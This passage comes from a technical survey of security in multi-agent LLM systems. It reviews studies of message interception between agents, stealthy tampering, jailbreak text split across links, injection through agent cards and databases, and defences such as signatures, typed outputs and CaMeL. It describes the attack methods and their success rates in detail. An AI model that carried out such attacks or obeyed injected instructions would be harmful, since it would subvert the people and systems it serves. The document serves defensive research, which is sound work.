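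The networks differ in more than topology, so these figures don't isolate its effect. The tree has six agents and the chain has three. In the chain and the tree, the last agent gives the answer, while in the other two networks a separate LLM judge reads the whole discussion and decides.

The differences also shrink or disappear when the attacker has other goals. When the attacker wanted the system to refuse to answer biology questions, the attack succeeded between 89.2% and 98.4% of the time in all four topologies and both frameworks. When the attacker wanted an extra function in the code for HumanEval's programming problems, the attack succeeded slightly more often against AutoGen's complete network (96.3%) than against its chain (95.2%). So the chain differs from the other topologies mainly when the attacker wants something that other agents would notice and dispute.

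The Camel results are less reliable because the study reports the numbers for two topologies inconsistently. In the main results, the attacker got the shifted biology answer in 48.7% of cases in the tree and 68.2% in the complete network. These figures are reversed in the later comparisons of victim position and persuasiveness, and nothing in the study shows which version is correct. Several HumanEval figures also differ between the main results and the comparison of positions. The Camel results therefore provide no evidence on whether a tree is safer than a complete network.

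### A second team gets a different order

In *MIRROR*, Lun, Kolte and colleagues (2026) rebuilt AiTM from its published description because no official code was available. They used Gemma-4-31B, a newer model, and 707 science and technology questions from the same collection. Their attacking agent copied the format of each intercepted message because simpler versions often crashed the receiving program, and a crash can look like resistance to the attack. The table gives the success rates for shifted answers, with both versions of the disputed Camel figures.

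| Study and framework | Chain | Tree | Complete | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, AutoGen | 93.1% | 40.7% | 43.9% | 51.5% |
| Lun and colleagues, AutoGen | 20.1% | 57.9% | 83.7% | 78.2% |
| He and colleagues, Camel | 81.7% | 48.7% or 68.2% | 68.2% or 48.7% | 52.4% |
| Lun and colleagues, Camel | 89.8% | 1.4% | 26.6% | 3.1% |

In AutoGen, the chain changes from the easiest topology to attack to the hardest. In Camel it remains the easiest, but the tree and the random network become almost immune. The two teams used different models, questions and attack wording. They may also have counted different things, since Lun and colleagues define success as a final output that is wrong because of the manipulation. Lun and colleagues advise against relying on their absolute figures. Still, a general rule that chains are weak and dense networks strong should hold despite these differences,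 and it does not. On programming problems in AutoGen, the rebuilt attack succeeded every time in every topology.

### Choosing the victim

An attacker's success can depend more on which agent's messages they intercept than on the shape of the network. In AutoGen's complete network, where agents speak in a fixed order, He et al. moved the attack from the second speaker to the third, and success with the shifted biology answer rose from 43.9% to 95.3%. In the tree network, moving it from a child to a parent raised success from 40.7% to 67.4%. A late speaker or a parent probably has more influence because fewer agents can object afterwards. Success at causing refusals barely changed in the complete network, rising from 94.9% to 95.8%, because it was already near the maximum.

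The attacker in this threat model does not know the communication structure, yet someone has to choose the victim, and here the researchers did. Let $p_v$ be the success rate when agent $v$ is the victim and $q_v$ the probability that the attacker ends up on the link into $v$. An attacker who takes whatever link is available succeeds with probability

$$\sum_v q_v\, p_v \ \le\ \max_v p_v,$$

while one who can choose any link gets the maximum on the right. If the second and third speakers are equally likely victims, the left side is 69.6%. Choosing the third speaker adds about 26 percentage points, without any improvement in the attack itself.

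To choose the best target, an attacker has to know which agent matters most and be able to reach it. An attacker who intercepts the third speaker's messages can probably work out the speaking order from them, but one who can intercept only the second speaker's messages gains nothing from knowing that the third would be a better target. *MESA* assumes the attacker knows which agent matters most, and in its adaptive setting the attacker may also estimate which channels matter most and where the defender has concentrated protection. A success rate measured on one fixed victim could therefore be too low for an attacker who can choose the victim and too high for one who can't.

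### How limited is the attacker's knowledge?

He and colleagues assume that their attacker does not know the system's internal configuration. But their standing instruction to the attacking agent is to fit its messages to the victim's "predefined role", which is part of that configuration. The attacker might infer the role, since messages to a programmer agent usually contain plans and requests for code, but it would need to read some traffic first, and the inference could fail. If the researchers supplied the role, the attacker knew more than the threat model allows.

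The attacker also had a well-prepared story. The researchers wrote a separate set of instructions for each goal, at three levels of persuasiveness that differed in claimed expertise, reasoning, evidence and firmness. All the main results use the most persuasive level. For the shifted biology answer in AutoGen, the effect was large:

| Persuasiveness | Tree | Complete network |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 19.5% | 13.6% |
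| Middle | 27.1% | 30.3% |
| Highest | 40.7% | 43.9% |

The attacker has the same access in every row, so better writing alone can double or triple the success rate. In the chain, each message passes only once, so the attacking agent can't improve on its first attempt in a later exchange.

The model behind the attacking agent matters too, although the figures here are again inconsistent. In their comparison of models, He and colleagues attribute the 43.9% in the complete network to an attacker running on the older GPT-3.5-turbo and report 57.9% for GPT-4o, but in their main results they report 43.9% for GPT-4o. The default attack may therefore have been about 14 points stronger than the main results show, or the comparison may be mislabeled. He and colleagues also applied AiTM to two complete software-writing systems, MetaGPT and ChatDev, where the victim's job made a large difference.

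### Several links and small changes

AiTM's messages are easy to spot. An agent, or anyone monitoring the link, could notice that an order about answer letters has arrived in place of an expected biology argument. *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who tries to stay hidden. This attacker controls some of the links but cannot alter the agents' internal states. The attacker watches the system over many rounds, and in each round either picks an agent to target or leaves the messages alone.

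Their method, MAST, limits how far an altered message $m'$ may depart from the original $m$. It compares their embeddings, $w(m')$ and $w(m)$, and requires

$$\cos\big(w(m'),\, w(m)\big) > 0.92.$$

A second condition requires the subject, verb and object of the two messages to have an average similarity of at least 0.80. An attacker can still make harmful changes within these limits, because altering a quantity or condition can reverse a conclusion while most of the text stays the same. In one physics example, the attacker slightly changed numerical relationships in the first two rounds and did nothing in the third, but the agents carried the error forward and agreed on a wrong answer.

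An LLM "tamper defender" checked whether each message fitted its sender and the task, and whether it contained anything malicious. Across six kinds of task and three topologies, MAST's success rate ranged from 71.8% to 95.3%. Its stealthiness score, which is based on the defender's verdicts, ranged from 67.5% to 82.6%. AiTM with a chosen behaviour succeeded in 47.6% to 81.8% of cases and scored 29.6% to 48.5% for stealthiness.

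Staying stealthy reduces this attacker's success only slightly. On general-knowledge questions, removing the condition on subject, verb and object raised success from 80.7% to 84.5%, but lowered stealthiness from 71.7% to 52.1%. Training has a much larger effect, as success on the same questions was only 36.3% without it. Yan and colleagues trained the attacker's model on simulated multi-agent systems, with tasks from the same three benchmarks they used for the tests. An attacker who faces an unfamiliar system and can't train beforehand would have a success rate closer to 36.3%.

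The comparison with AiTM favours MAST in two ways. MAST's model chooses its own goal for each task, and an attack counts as successful if that goal appears in the output, whereas AiTM has to achieve a fixed goal that may be harder. Yan and colleagues also averaged AiTM's results over all three levels of persuasiveness, because persuasive messages are easier to detect, so the success rate they report for AiTM is lower than its best.

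The stealthiness figures also don't mean that the attack is invisible. If each altered message independently has a 75% chance of passing, three altered messages all pass only 42% of the time. A system that stopped at the first warning would therefore block many of the attacks that count as successes here. Most of these tests used agents running on Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024. When GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced it, the attack's success rate on the general-knowledge questions fell by 9 to 18 points, depending on the topology, but stayed above 60%.

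### Is there a link to intercept?

Whether anyone could intercept these messages depends on where the agents run. Yan and colleagues point out that frameworks such as AutoGen and MetaGPT mostly pass messages through function calls or between processes on one machine. If the programming team runs this way on a single laptop, there is no network link to tap. Someone who can change what one function passes to another has already broken into the program and could also rewrite the agents' instructions or the finished code, so it would be odd to defend against an attacker who is limited to one victim's incoming messages.

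The assumption makes more sense when the agents run on different servers. Suppose another company hosts the tester. The programmer's code then crosses the internet and may pass through a gateway, which directs requests to the right service, or a message broker, which stores and forwards them. Someone who breaks into the tester's gateway can read and change everything sent to the tester but perhaps no other messages, which is close to AiTM's threat model.

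All three teams simulated the interception. Lun and colleagues, for example, ran their separate delivery routes inside one process. The success rates therefore measure only the chance of harm once the attacker is on the link, which is the second factor in the earlier formula.

### What encryption and signing remove

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption behind secure web addresses, stops an outsider on the network from reading the programmer's code or changing it unnoticed between the two ends of a connection. In the mutual version, both ends also prove their identity. But if the code travels through a gateway, the first connection ends there, and the gateway decrypts the message and sends it on through a second connection. Whoever controls the gateway can therefore do everything AiTM requires, even though both connections are properly encrypted.

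A digital signature closes this gap. The sender computes the signature from the message with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the message has not changed. A gateway can still read a signed message but cannot alter it without invalidating the signature. To keep the code secret from the gateway as well, the programmer would have to encrypt it so that only the tester can decrypt it.

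A signature also has to cover the message's context. If the programmer signs only the words "all tests passed, release the code", an attacker can save that message and resend it in a later project. Dolev and Yao's repair, which ties the sender's name to the secret, addresses a similar problem. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) ties each signed message to a task identifier and a value used only for that task.

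They tested signing on a multi-agent system with 48 artificial tasks, such as setting access rights or approving payments under given requirements. An orchestrator listed the requirements in a form that ordinary code could check, other agents proposed settings, and a final agent combined the proposals. The attacker rewrote one requirement on its way from the orchestrator. When the list was unsigned, the system running on Qwen3-8B carried out a decision that broke the user's requirements in 79.2% of runs, because the code checked the decision against the forged requirement. This never happened when the list was signed.

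However, the system with signatures also completed none of the attacked tasks correctly. It detected the change and stopped in 97.9% of runs, and the rest failed for other reasons. An attacker on the link can make the system refuse all work, one of AiTM's two goals, by corrupting every message. Signing protects integrity here, but availability needs another measure, such as resending the message by a different path.

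Like the analyst that signs a plan with a planted step in it, an honest orchestrator can also sign a wrong list. Chen and colleagues tested this by injecting one hostile line before the orchestrator's list was complete. The share of runs that ended in a harmful decision rose in all three models:

| Model | Signed list, no attack | Signed list, injection before signing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% |
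| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% |

In every harmful run under this attack, the list was already wrong when the system signed it, and the signatures verified correctly. The models tested were small, and larger ones may extract requirements more reliably. An extra check before signing blocked all the injected cases, but it also refused 45.8% of harmless requests with Qwen3-8B. The check's word lists came from the same templates as the attacks, so it would probably catch fewer attacks with new wording.

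Signatures require someone to issue, store and replace keys for every agent. Lun and colleagues propose a weaker protection, MIRROR, for systems where this is impractical. The sender transmits one message over $k$ routes, some carrying the full text and the others only a short fingerprint of it. The receiver accepts the message if more than half of the $k$ routes deliver the same fingerprint. An attacker who controls $c$ routes cannot get a changed message accepted as long as

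$$c < \frac{k}{2}.$$

In tests with five routes, the attack never succeeded when the attacker held two routes and always succeeded when the attacker held three. This confirms that the program matches the mathematics, but not that real routes are independent. Five routes through one cloud provider count as a single route if the attacker breaks into that provider. If the routes are split two, two and one across three providers, the system can withstand the loss of any one provider. Lun and colleagues recommend signatures wherever an organisation already manages keys. Neither signatures nor multiple routes help if the sending agent is compromised.

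### Protocols between organisations

The main test of these ideas in deployed systems is Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that lets one organisation's agents find another's and delegate tasks to them. Google released it in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation that June. A2A uses encrypted web connections, which make it hard for an outsider on the network to read or alter messages. Each agent publishes an "agent card", a file that describes its skills, its address and how to log in. Publishers can sign their cards but don't have to. Chen and colleagues note that A2A defines no corresponding fields to protect the integrity of messages. A gateway that decrypts A2A traffic can therefore alter it, unless developers add their own protection.

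In the Dolev–Yao model, the attacker can also be a legitimate user, which AiTM leaves out. Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of attacker for A2A in *A2ABreak*. They assumed that the attacker logs in properly and obeys every rule, and that all optional safeguards are switched on. They used language models to turn the text of A2A version 1.0.0 into a formal model with 37 states and 76 transitions, then searched it for sequences of permitted steps that violate one of the protocol's own security goals, and found 11 weaknesses.

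A2A gives each conversation an identifier but does not tie it to an owner, so one client can insert tasks into another client's conversation and read what has accumulated there. Delegation creates another weakness. Suppose the programmer asks a second agent for help, and this agent passes the work to a third. Each agent proves its identity only to the next one, so the third cannot verify who made the original request. A dishonest agent in the middle can exploit this to collect login credentials that others forward through it. Encryption prevents neither attack because the attacker is a legitimate endpoint of the connection.

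These are weaknesses in the specification, and a careful developer could add the missing checks. Expert reviewers judged 11 of the automated search's 15 findings correct, a precision of 73.3%. Lotfi and colleagues reported the two most serious weaknesses to the protocol's maintainers, who are working with them on changes.

Public use of A2A is still limited. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid agent cards. Two reviewers judged 282 of them benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. They assessed only the cards' text, not the agents' behaviour, and the survey could not count agents on companies' private networks. One card, for an agent that analyses cryptocurrency markets, contained an instruction to recommend that agent above all others. Signing the card would not have prevented this, because the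 instruction came from the card's own publisher.

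## How far do agent roles and fixed message formats limit an attacker?

A signature identifies who sent a message but doesn't limit what the message can contain. Designers can limit the content with a role-restricted format, which allows an agent to send only what its role requires, such as a plan, a piece of code or one of four answers.

Let $X$ be the set of all possible messages and $F$ the smaller set that the receiver accepts from a given sender. The receiver's program rejects everything else, so an attacker who controls the message has to reach the goal with a member of $F$:

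$$\max_{m \in F} P(\text{goal} \mid m) \ \le\ \max_{m \in X} P(\text{goal} \mid m).$$

Restricting messages to $F$ can't give this attacker any new options. How much it limits the attacker depends on whether $F$ still contains a message that serves the attacker's goal.

### A channel of two bits

Suppose an agent may answer a multiple-choice question only with A, B, C or D. A message chosen from $N$ possibilities carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits of information, so each answer carries at most $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. A program of 1,000 characters takes up about 8,000 bits, so an attacker cannot send it as an answer. But the format allows wrong answers as well as right ones, so it does not hinder an attacker who wants the system to output C instead of B.

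This format would have stopped He and colleagues' attack on biology questions, which tried to shift each answer four letters along, because it does not permit the letters E to H. It would not have protected against an attacker who only wanted the answers to be wrong.

The two-bit limit applies to each message separately. An attacker could send the whole program spread across 4,000 answers, although this only matters if something at the other end assembles the answers into code and runs it. A short message can also do a lot of damage if it triggers an important action. If the tester agent reports only "pass" or "fail", and a pass releases the software to customers, an attacker needs just one bit to release faulty code.

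### Enforced formats and requested formats

Constrained decoding enforces a format while the model is writing by removing every token that would break the format from the model's options at each step. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends this method, with a simpler fallback of checking the finished reply and asking again if it doesn't fit. *SPA* (2026), a defence for agents that keep information between requests, gives no tools to the model that reads untrusted text, and the program's interface to that model accepts only replies that match a fixed schema.

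Other designs request a format in a prompt but don't enforce it. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the security of multi-agent systems, includes a defence in which one model summarises untrusted content for another. The summarising model is prompted not to reproduce long quotations, untrusted web addresses or anything that looks like an instruction. But its summary is free text, and it reads the attacker's words directly. If the attacker misleads this model, $F$ is again the set of all messages.

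Constrained decoding limits what the sender's model can write, but it doesn't stop an attacker on the link from replacing the message. The receiver therefore needs its own parser to check whether each message has the right form.

A parser checks only a message's form. It can confirm that a message is valid Python, but a valid program can still steal files, and its comments can contain any sentence the attacker likes. Requiring an agent to send only code is therefore a loose restriction, and requiring it to send only a plan is even looser.

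### MetaGPT and ChatDev

He and colleagues tested their attack on two systems that organise agents like a software company. In both, the attacker rewrote the messages sent to one victim agent, trying to add a function to the finished program that would list the names of the user's files. All the agents ran on GPT-4o. The tasks came from HumanEval, MBPP (974 short programming problems) and the public part of SoftwareDev, a set of larger projects.

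| System and victim | SoftwareDev | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, product manager | 100% | 90.4% | 95.1% |
| MetaGPT, architect | 100% | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| MetaGPT, project manager | 100% | 97.6% | 96.3% |
| MetaGPT, engineer | 100% | 75.7% | 80.4% |
| ChatDev, chief product officer (CPO) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ChatDev, chief executive (CEO) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ChatDev, chief technology officer (CTO) | 45.4% | 52.7% | 55.9% |
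| ChatDev, programmer | 63.6% | 60.1% | 69.3% |

MetaGPT's product manager writes no code, but this hardly hindered the attacker, who could put the extra function into a requirement. On the two sets of short problems, the attack was least successful against the engineer. Perhaps a function added late looks out of place, whereas one already in the requirements looks like part of the job by the time it reaches the engineer. He et al. attribute MetaGPT's weakness to its chain structure and to the lack of any step that monitors or corrects the agents' work.

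ChatDev also works through a chain of phases, with two agents discussing the task in each. Unlike MetaGPT, it fixes the goal and output of every phase. In the first phase, for example, the agents may discuss only what kind of product to build (its modality). He and colleagues believe the attack failed at the CPO and CEO because a request for an extra function doesn't fit that phase's output. The CTO and the programmer take part in the coding phase, where the output is code and can include the attacker's function.

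The explanation is plausible, but He and colleagues got it from inspecting ChatDev's implementation and did not test it by running ChatDev without the restrictions. The two systems also differ in other ways. For example, ChatDev's agents discuss their work in pairs, and one of the agents is a reviewer.

The 0% result reflects 164 failures in a row, which would be unlikely if the true success rate on problems like HumanEval's were above about 2%. The SoftwareDev figures are much weaker evidence because that set was probably tiny. Its rates of 45.4% and 63.6% are what 5 and 7 successes in 11 would give. But the 0% result covers only one attack with one goal. The attacker's instructions presented the function as a new rule for all code, which suits a discussion about programming better than one about what kind of product to build. An attacker who knew the format of the first phase could instead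 try to make the team build the wrong kind of product, which the format allows. He et al. did not test that goal or try to make either system refuse its work.

Strict message formats could be a defence, but they don't suit systems in which agents need to debate freely, such as those for scientific research.

### When the attacker is the user

Restricting each agent to a narrow job can help a different attacker: a malicious user who asks the system to carry out a harmful task. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) studied this attacker by comparing a single agent with 12 multi-agent designs. They used three sets of harmful tasks, with 100 in a web browser (BrowserART), 160 that ask for malicious code (RedCode-Gen) and 44 on a desktop computer (OS-Harm).

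In several designs, an orchestrator divides the task among specialists. On BrowserART with four specialists, one can only click, another can only fill in text, and the others scroll or open pages. Hagag and colleagues sorted each run into one of four outcomes. The system refused while planning, refused after the work had been handed out, took some harmful actions without finishing, or completed the harmful task. With GPT-4o, the results included these:

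| Tasks and design | Refused at planning | Refused during execution | Some harmful actions | Harmful task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, single agent | 75% | 1% | 14% | 10% |
| Browser, orchestrator and one executor | 94% | 0% | 1% | 5% |
| Browser, orchestrator and two specialists | 40% | 2% | 20% | 38% |
| Browser, orchestrator and four specialists | 45% | 2% | 22% | 31% |
| Browser, four agents without an orchestrator | 78% | 4% | 11% | 7% |
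| Code, single agent | 84.4% | 2.5% | 3.8% | 9.4% |
| Code, orchestrator and four specialists | 25.6% | 31.9% | 25.0% | 17.5% |
| Code, chain of four specialists | 8.1% | 26.2% | 23.1% | 42.5% |

With three specialists, the system completed 27% of the harmful browser tasks. Across the specialist designs, specialisation raised the rate from 10% to between 27% and 38%, though with only 100 tasks the differences among those designs could be chance. The effect was small on the desktop tasks, where the completion rate rose from 4.5% with a single agent to 9.1% with four specialists, a difference of two tasks. Adding an orchestrator with only one executor lowered the rate for browser tasks but raised it for code tasks.

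Hagag and colleagues attribute the increase to what each specialist can see. A specialist starts with an empty context and receives only the orchestrator's instruction, such as to click a particular button. The click may send a fraudulent message, but the specialist can't tell this from the instruction. The software leaves the user's request out of the specialist's context unless the orchestrator copies it in.

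This can only be part of the explanation, because the orchestrator sees the whole request and also became less likely to refuse it. The refusal rate at the planning stage fell from 75% with a single agent to 40–45% with specialists. According to Hagag and colleagues, the orchestrators broke requests into steps without assessing whether they were safe.

Another of their experiments suggests that the specialists' narrow view is not the main cause. When all the agents in the four-specialist browser design could read each other's actions and reasoning, the share of completed harmful tasks went from 31% to 33%, and refusals during execution stayed at 2%. If missing context were the main problem, sharing it should have led to more refusals. The design without an orchestrator, in which every agent sees the full task, completed only 7% of harmful tasks. But it also completed 81% of harmless tasks,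 compared with 97.6% for the four-specialist design, so poor coordination may explain some of its apparent safety.

For code, the specialists refused much more often, probably because malware is easier to recognise than a click. The chain, in which agents design, write, review and test the program in turn, was the worst design here. Hagag and colleagues suspect that a harmful request looks like an ordinary specification by the second step.

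The effect also depended strongly on the model. Using two specialists raised the share of browser tasks completed from 9% to 40% with Qwen3-VL and from 27% to 42% with Llama 70B. In every role design, that share stayed at or below 7% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 3% with GPT-5.4, the newest OpenAI model tested. GPT-5.4 completed none of the malicious-code tasks in any design.

GPT-5.4 looks less safe when each stage is measured separately. In one browser design, the orchestrator wrote a structured plan and handed all of it to a single executor. Refusals at planning fell to 61%, from 93% for a single agent, and the share of runs with at least one harmful action rose from 3% to 28%. The system finished the harmful task in only 3% of runs, so an attack success rate that counts completed tasks would miss most of this change.

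Small differences between these figures deserve little weight, because some outcomes are probably still misjudged. Language models judged them, and after a first round of corrections the team checked a tenth of the remaining logs by hand and disagreed with 7% of the judgements. The team corrected the errors it found but did not check the other logs.

A narrow role limits an attacker who controls one agent, since an agent that can only click can do little alone. But a malicious user can draw on every specialist, because the orchestrator assigns them all to the user's request.

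### Limits on length

A link can also limit the length of a message, but this is a much looser limit than a choice among four answers. Thirty tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can hold about 500 bits, enough for a clear instruction.

An attacker may also be able to use several links at once. *Agents Under Siege* (Khan, Tan et al., 2025) studies an attacker who can send text to one agent and wants to make another agent, which they can't reach directly, produce harmful content. Each link carries a limited number of tokens, and some links have safety filters. The attack splits the text across several routes and works whatever order the pieces arrive in, because the target joins everything it has received into one context.

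If link $e$ can carry $F(e)$ tokens, a standard result about networks gives the most that can reach the target at one time:

$$\text{maximum flow} = \min_{C} \sum_{e \in C} F(e),$$

where $C$ ranges over the sets of links whose removal would cut the target off from the attacker. A target with three incoming links of 50 tokens each may therefore receive up to 150. To keep an attacker's text short, a designer has to limit what accumulates at the receiver as well as what each link carries.

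On JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the attack succeeded in 72.6% of cases against Llama-2-7B and 46.2% against Llama-3.1-8B. The same requests sent plainly never succeeded. The success rate was about 78% in a complete network and 60% in a chain, which has only one route.

These rates are for an attacker who knows which agents are connected, how much each link can carry, which links have filters and roughly how likely each filter is to catch the text. The attacker also knows the target's model and tunes the text with gradients, which requires a copy of that model or a similar one. For example, texts tuned on Llama-2-7B succeeded against Mistral-7B in 71% of cases. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of systems with four specialised agents, assumes only that the attacker knows each agent's role and tools.

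Khan and colleagues also assume that agents pass their inputs on to their neighbours, but an analyst agent that rewrites what it reads in its own words would probably garble many of the pieces. They tested only small open models, with at most nine billion parameters, and kept the limits and filters fixed, so the attack may not carry over to stronger models or to networks whose limits and filters change.

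### Typed outputs as a defence

Narrow formats are most useful between an agent that reads untrusted text and an agent that can act. Most defences of this kind build on the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. In this pattern, a privileged model plans the work and uses the tools but never reads untrusted text, which is left to a quarantined model that has no tools.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies the pattern by having the privileged model, which sees only the user's request, write a program to carry it out. The program stores the quarantined model's answers in variables and can pass them along, but the privileged model can't read them. As *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) explains, CaMeL combines this separation with information-flow control, which labels data by its origin and can stop it from reaching a sensitive tool. An injected instruction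 can change a variable's value but can't add a step to the program.

A privileged model that can't read any of the answers can't react to them. Typed outputs relax this rule by letting it read a few kinds of value. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that looks for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and returns only "yes" or "no". An attacker can write a malicious file that gets classified as an invoice, which a fake invoice would also achieve, but can't use it to make the assistant send other files.

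*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) allows four data types: whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a list the developer wrote. The program enforces them with a schema. In the paper's shopping agent, the quarantined model gives each customer review one score from 0 to 10 for how strongly it supports the product and another for its relevance. The two scores have 121 possible combinations, or just under seven bits. The privileged model sees the median scores, so a single hostile review has little influence.

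Jacob and colleagues tested this agent and two others, with and without the typed format:

| Task and model | Success without attack, free text | Success without attack, typed | Attack success, free text | Attack success, typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling a meeting, GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing a software bug, GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

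The format did not reduce the number of successes when a few numbers or time slots could express what the privileged model needed to know. It reduced successes by about a third in bug fixing, where the quarantined model could report only the type of bug, the likely difficulty and a list of files and line numbers. Bug reports are written for people, and much of their useful content does not fit this format.

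The attack in the bug-fixing test asked the agent to create an unrelated file, and none of the values the message format permits can express that request. An attacker could still mislead the quarantined model into reporting the wrong lines, causing the privileged agent to change correct code. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but they treat it as misinformation rather than prompt injection and did not measure it.

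The types also need limits on size. A long enough whole number can encode any text, although the privileged model would have to decode it before the text could do any harm. Jacob and colleagues restrict the length of lists for this reason. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a looser format for a coding agent, which would see other people's code only as a description of its functions, with names of at most 30 characters. A name of that length made of letters, digits and underscores can hold about 179 bits, enough for a short phrase. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore call a successful injection unlikely rather than impossible.

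### What the guarantee leaves out

A fixed plan doesn't protect the content that passes through it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of such designs, includes a plan that answers an email using a quarantined model. An injection in the email cannot add a tool call, but if the quarantined model can also read the user's private notes, the injection can make it quote them in the reply. The plan then runs as written and sends the reply to the attacker. To stop the leak, a system also has to track where the text in the reply came from.

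Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, limit the values that reach a tool as well as the choice of tools. Their system decides on every action that changes something, such as a payment or a message, before it reads any untrusted text. When it later has to fill in a missing detail, the model picks from a list of candidates and never writes the value itself. Ordinary code then checks each recipient, amount, file or destination $a$ against the set $G(q)$ of values that the user stated in the request $q$, and allows the action only if

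$$a \in G(q) \quad \text{for every such } a.$$

If a user asks for a $50 payment to a named account, injected text cannot change the amount or the account. It can still influence dates, the wording of a message and the final answer to the user. If the request describes a recipient without naming them, CapLite has to ask for confirmation.

Xu and colleagues tested both designs on AgentDojo with 15 open-weight models, 13 of which had at most 12 billion parameters. The table gives averages over the models.

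| Defence | Successful attacks in 13,935 runs | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,322 | 59.4% | 50.2% | 28,000 |
| CaMeL | 20 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0 | 28.1% | 29.0% | 17,100 |

CaMeL's security held up well with these models, but it became less useful because many of the smaller ones could not reliably write the programs it needs. With Granite-4.2-8B, 68% of runs never produced a working program. CapLite avoids this problem and is much cheaper to run, but it completed far fewer tasks than an undefended agent, mostly because the small models planned badly when they had to choose every action in advance. The finding that no attacks succeeded against CapLite excludes attacks that only try to put a sentence into the final answer, which CapLite does not defend against.

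### From one agent to several

In a multi-agent system, an attack can pass from one agent to another even when each is protected separately. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents on GPT-5.2, each protected by its own copy of CaMeL. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details. One agent fetched the details from a database, an orchestrator had them summarised, and a third agent sent the summary. An instruction hidden in the database made the third agent also email the data to an outsider.

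CaMeL worked as designed in the first two agents, whose programs did not change. The orchestrator's program then inserted the summary into a sentence that told the third agent what to send. The third agent treats whatever the orchestrator writes as its user's request, so its privileged model treated the hidden instruction as trusted. The analyst's plan would create the same gap in the programming team, even if the analyst and the programmer each ran CaMeL.

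Peters-Gill and colleagues close the gap with a second channel. In multi-CaMeL, the orchestrator sends its instruction in words but passes untrusted values separately, as variables that the receiving agent's privileged model cannot read. Each value keeps the labels that record where it came from. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate copies of CaMeL and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The benchmark's attacks therefore seldom succeeded through the gap, although the demonstration shows that an attack aimed at it can succeed. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks than the less protected versions, but the loss tended to shrink as models improved and was modest for the strongest ones.

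### The price of separation

These defences also take time and computing power. *AttriGuard* (2026), which presents a competing defence, measured CaMeL on AgentDojo and found that it lengthened the average task from 11 seconds to 165 with a Gemini model, and from 14 to 105 with a Llama model. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer screen, the defence raised the number of tokens the models wrote over 17 tasks from about 13,000 to 456,000, though the fees still totalled only $5.40.

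The loss of flexibility may be harder to accept. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey that compares the trade-offs of 41 defences, finds that most of them cannot support tasks in which the agent's next step depends on what it has just read. Fixing a reported bug is one such task, as is most of the programming team's work.

Developers will therefore be tempted to loosen the format. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, systems with information-flow control often relax their guarantees to stay usable, and a security reviewer should examine those exceptions. In the programming team, the tester's report might consist of a verdict, a file number and a line number. Adding a free-text comment field would make the report much more helpful to the programmer, but an attacker who had influenced the tester could use that field to send a complete instruction.

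## Do system, user and tool labels keep an attacker's text in its place?

A free-text field does less harm if the model reading it treats the text as information and never as instructions. Message roles are meant to ensure this. When the analyst agent opens a web page, the program labels the page as tool output, and the analyst's model should use it to plan the work without obeying anything in it.

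Threat models often assume that an attacker who can write only in the tool slot has only the tool slot's authority.

### From messages to one stream of tokens

A language model has a single input, a sequence of tokens. Before each call, the program turns the conversation into such a sequence with a chat template, a fixed set of formatting rules. If message $i$ has role $r_i$ and content $c_i$, the template produces something like

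$$\sigma\, r_1\, c_1\, \varepsilon\ \ \sigma\, r_2\, c_2\, \varepsilon\ \ \sigma\, r_3\, c_3\, \varepsilon\ \dots$$

where $\sigma$ marks the start of a message and $\varepsilon$ its end. Both are special tokens, which only the template should be able to insert. If a web page contains a typed copy of $\sigma$, the program splits the copy into several ordinary tokens, so it differs from the real marker.

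In principle, this makes the author of any passage easy to find. The model only has to go back to the last real $\sigma$ and read the role after it. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-layer network that does this, and proves that it finds the right role in any conversation up to a chosen length, whatever the attacker writes.

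The model also has to rank instructions by their source. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed an instruction hierarchy, in which developers train models to prioritize system messages over user messages and user messages over tool outputs. OpenAI later trained its open-weight gpt-oss models on a similar ranking, as Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) note in *Position, Role or Label?*. A model that follows the hierarchy should ignore instructions in a web page that conflict with the user's.

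The assumption about the tool slot therefore holds only if the attacker cannot produce the real marker tokens and the model goes by those tokens even when the text reads as if someone else wrote it. A developer can check the first condition in the program, but the second depends on what the model has learned.

### Imitated markers

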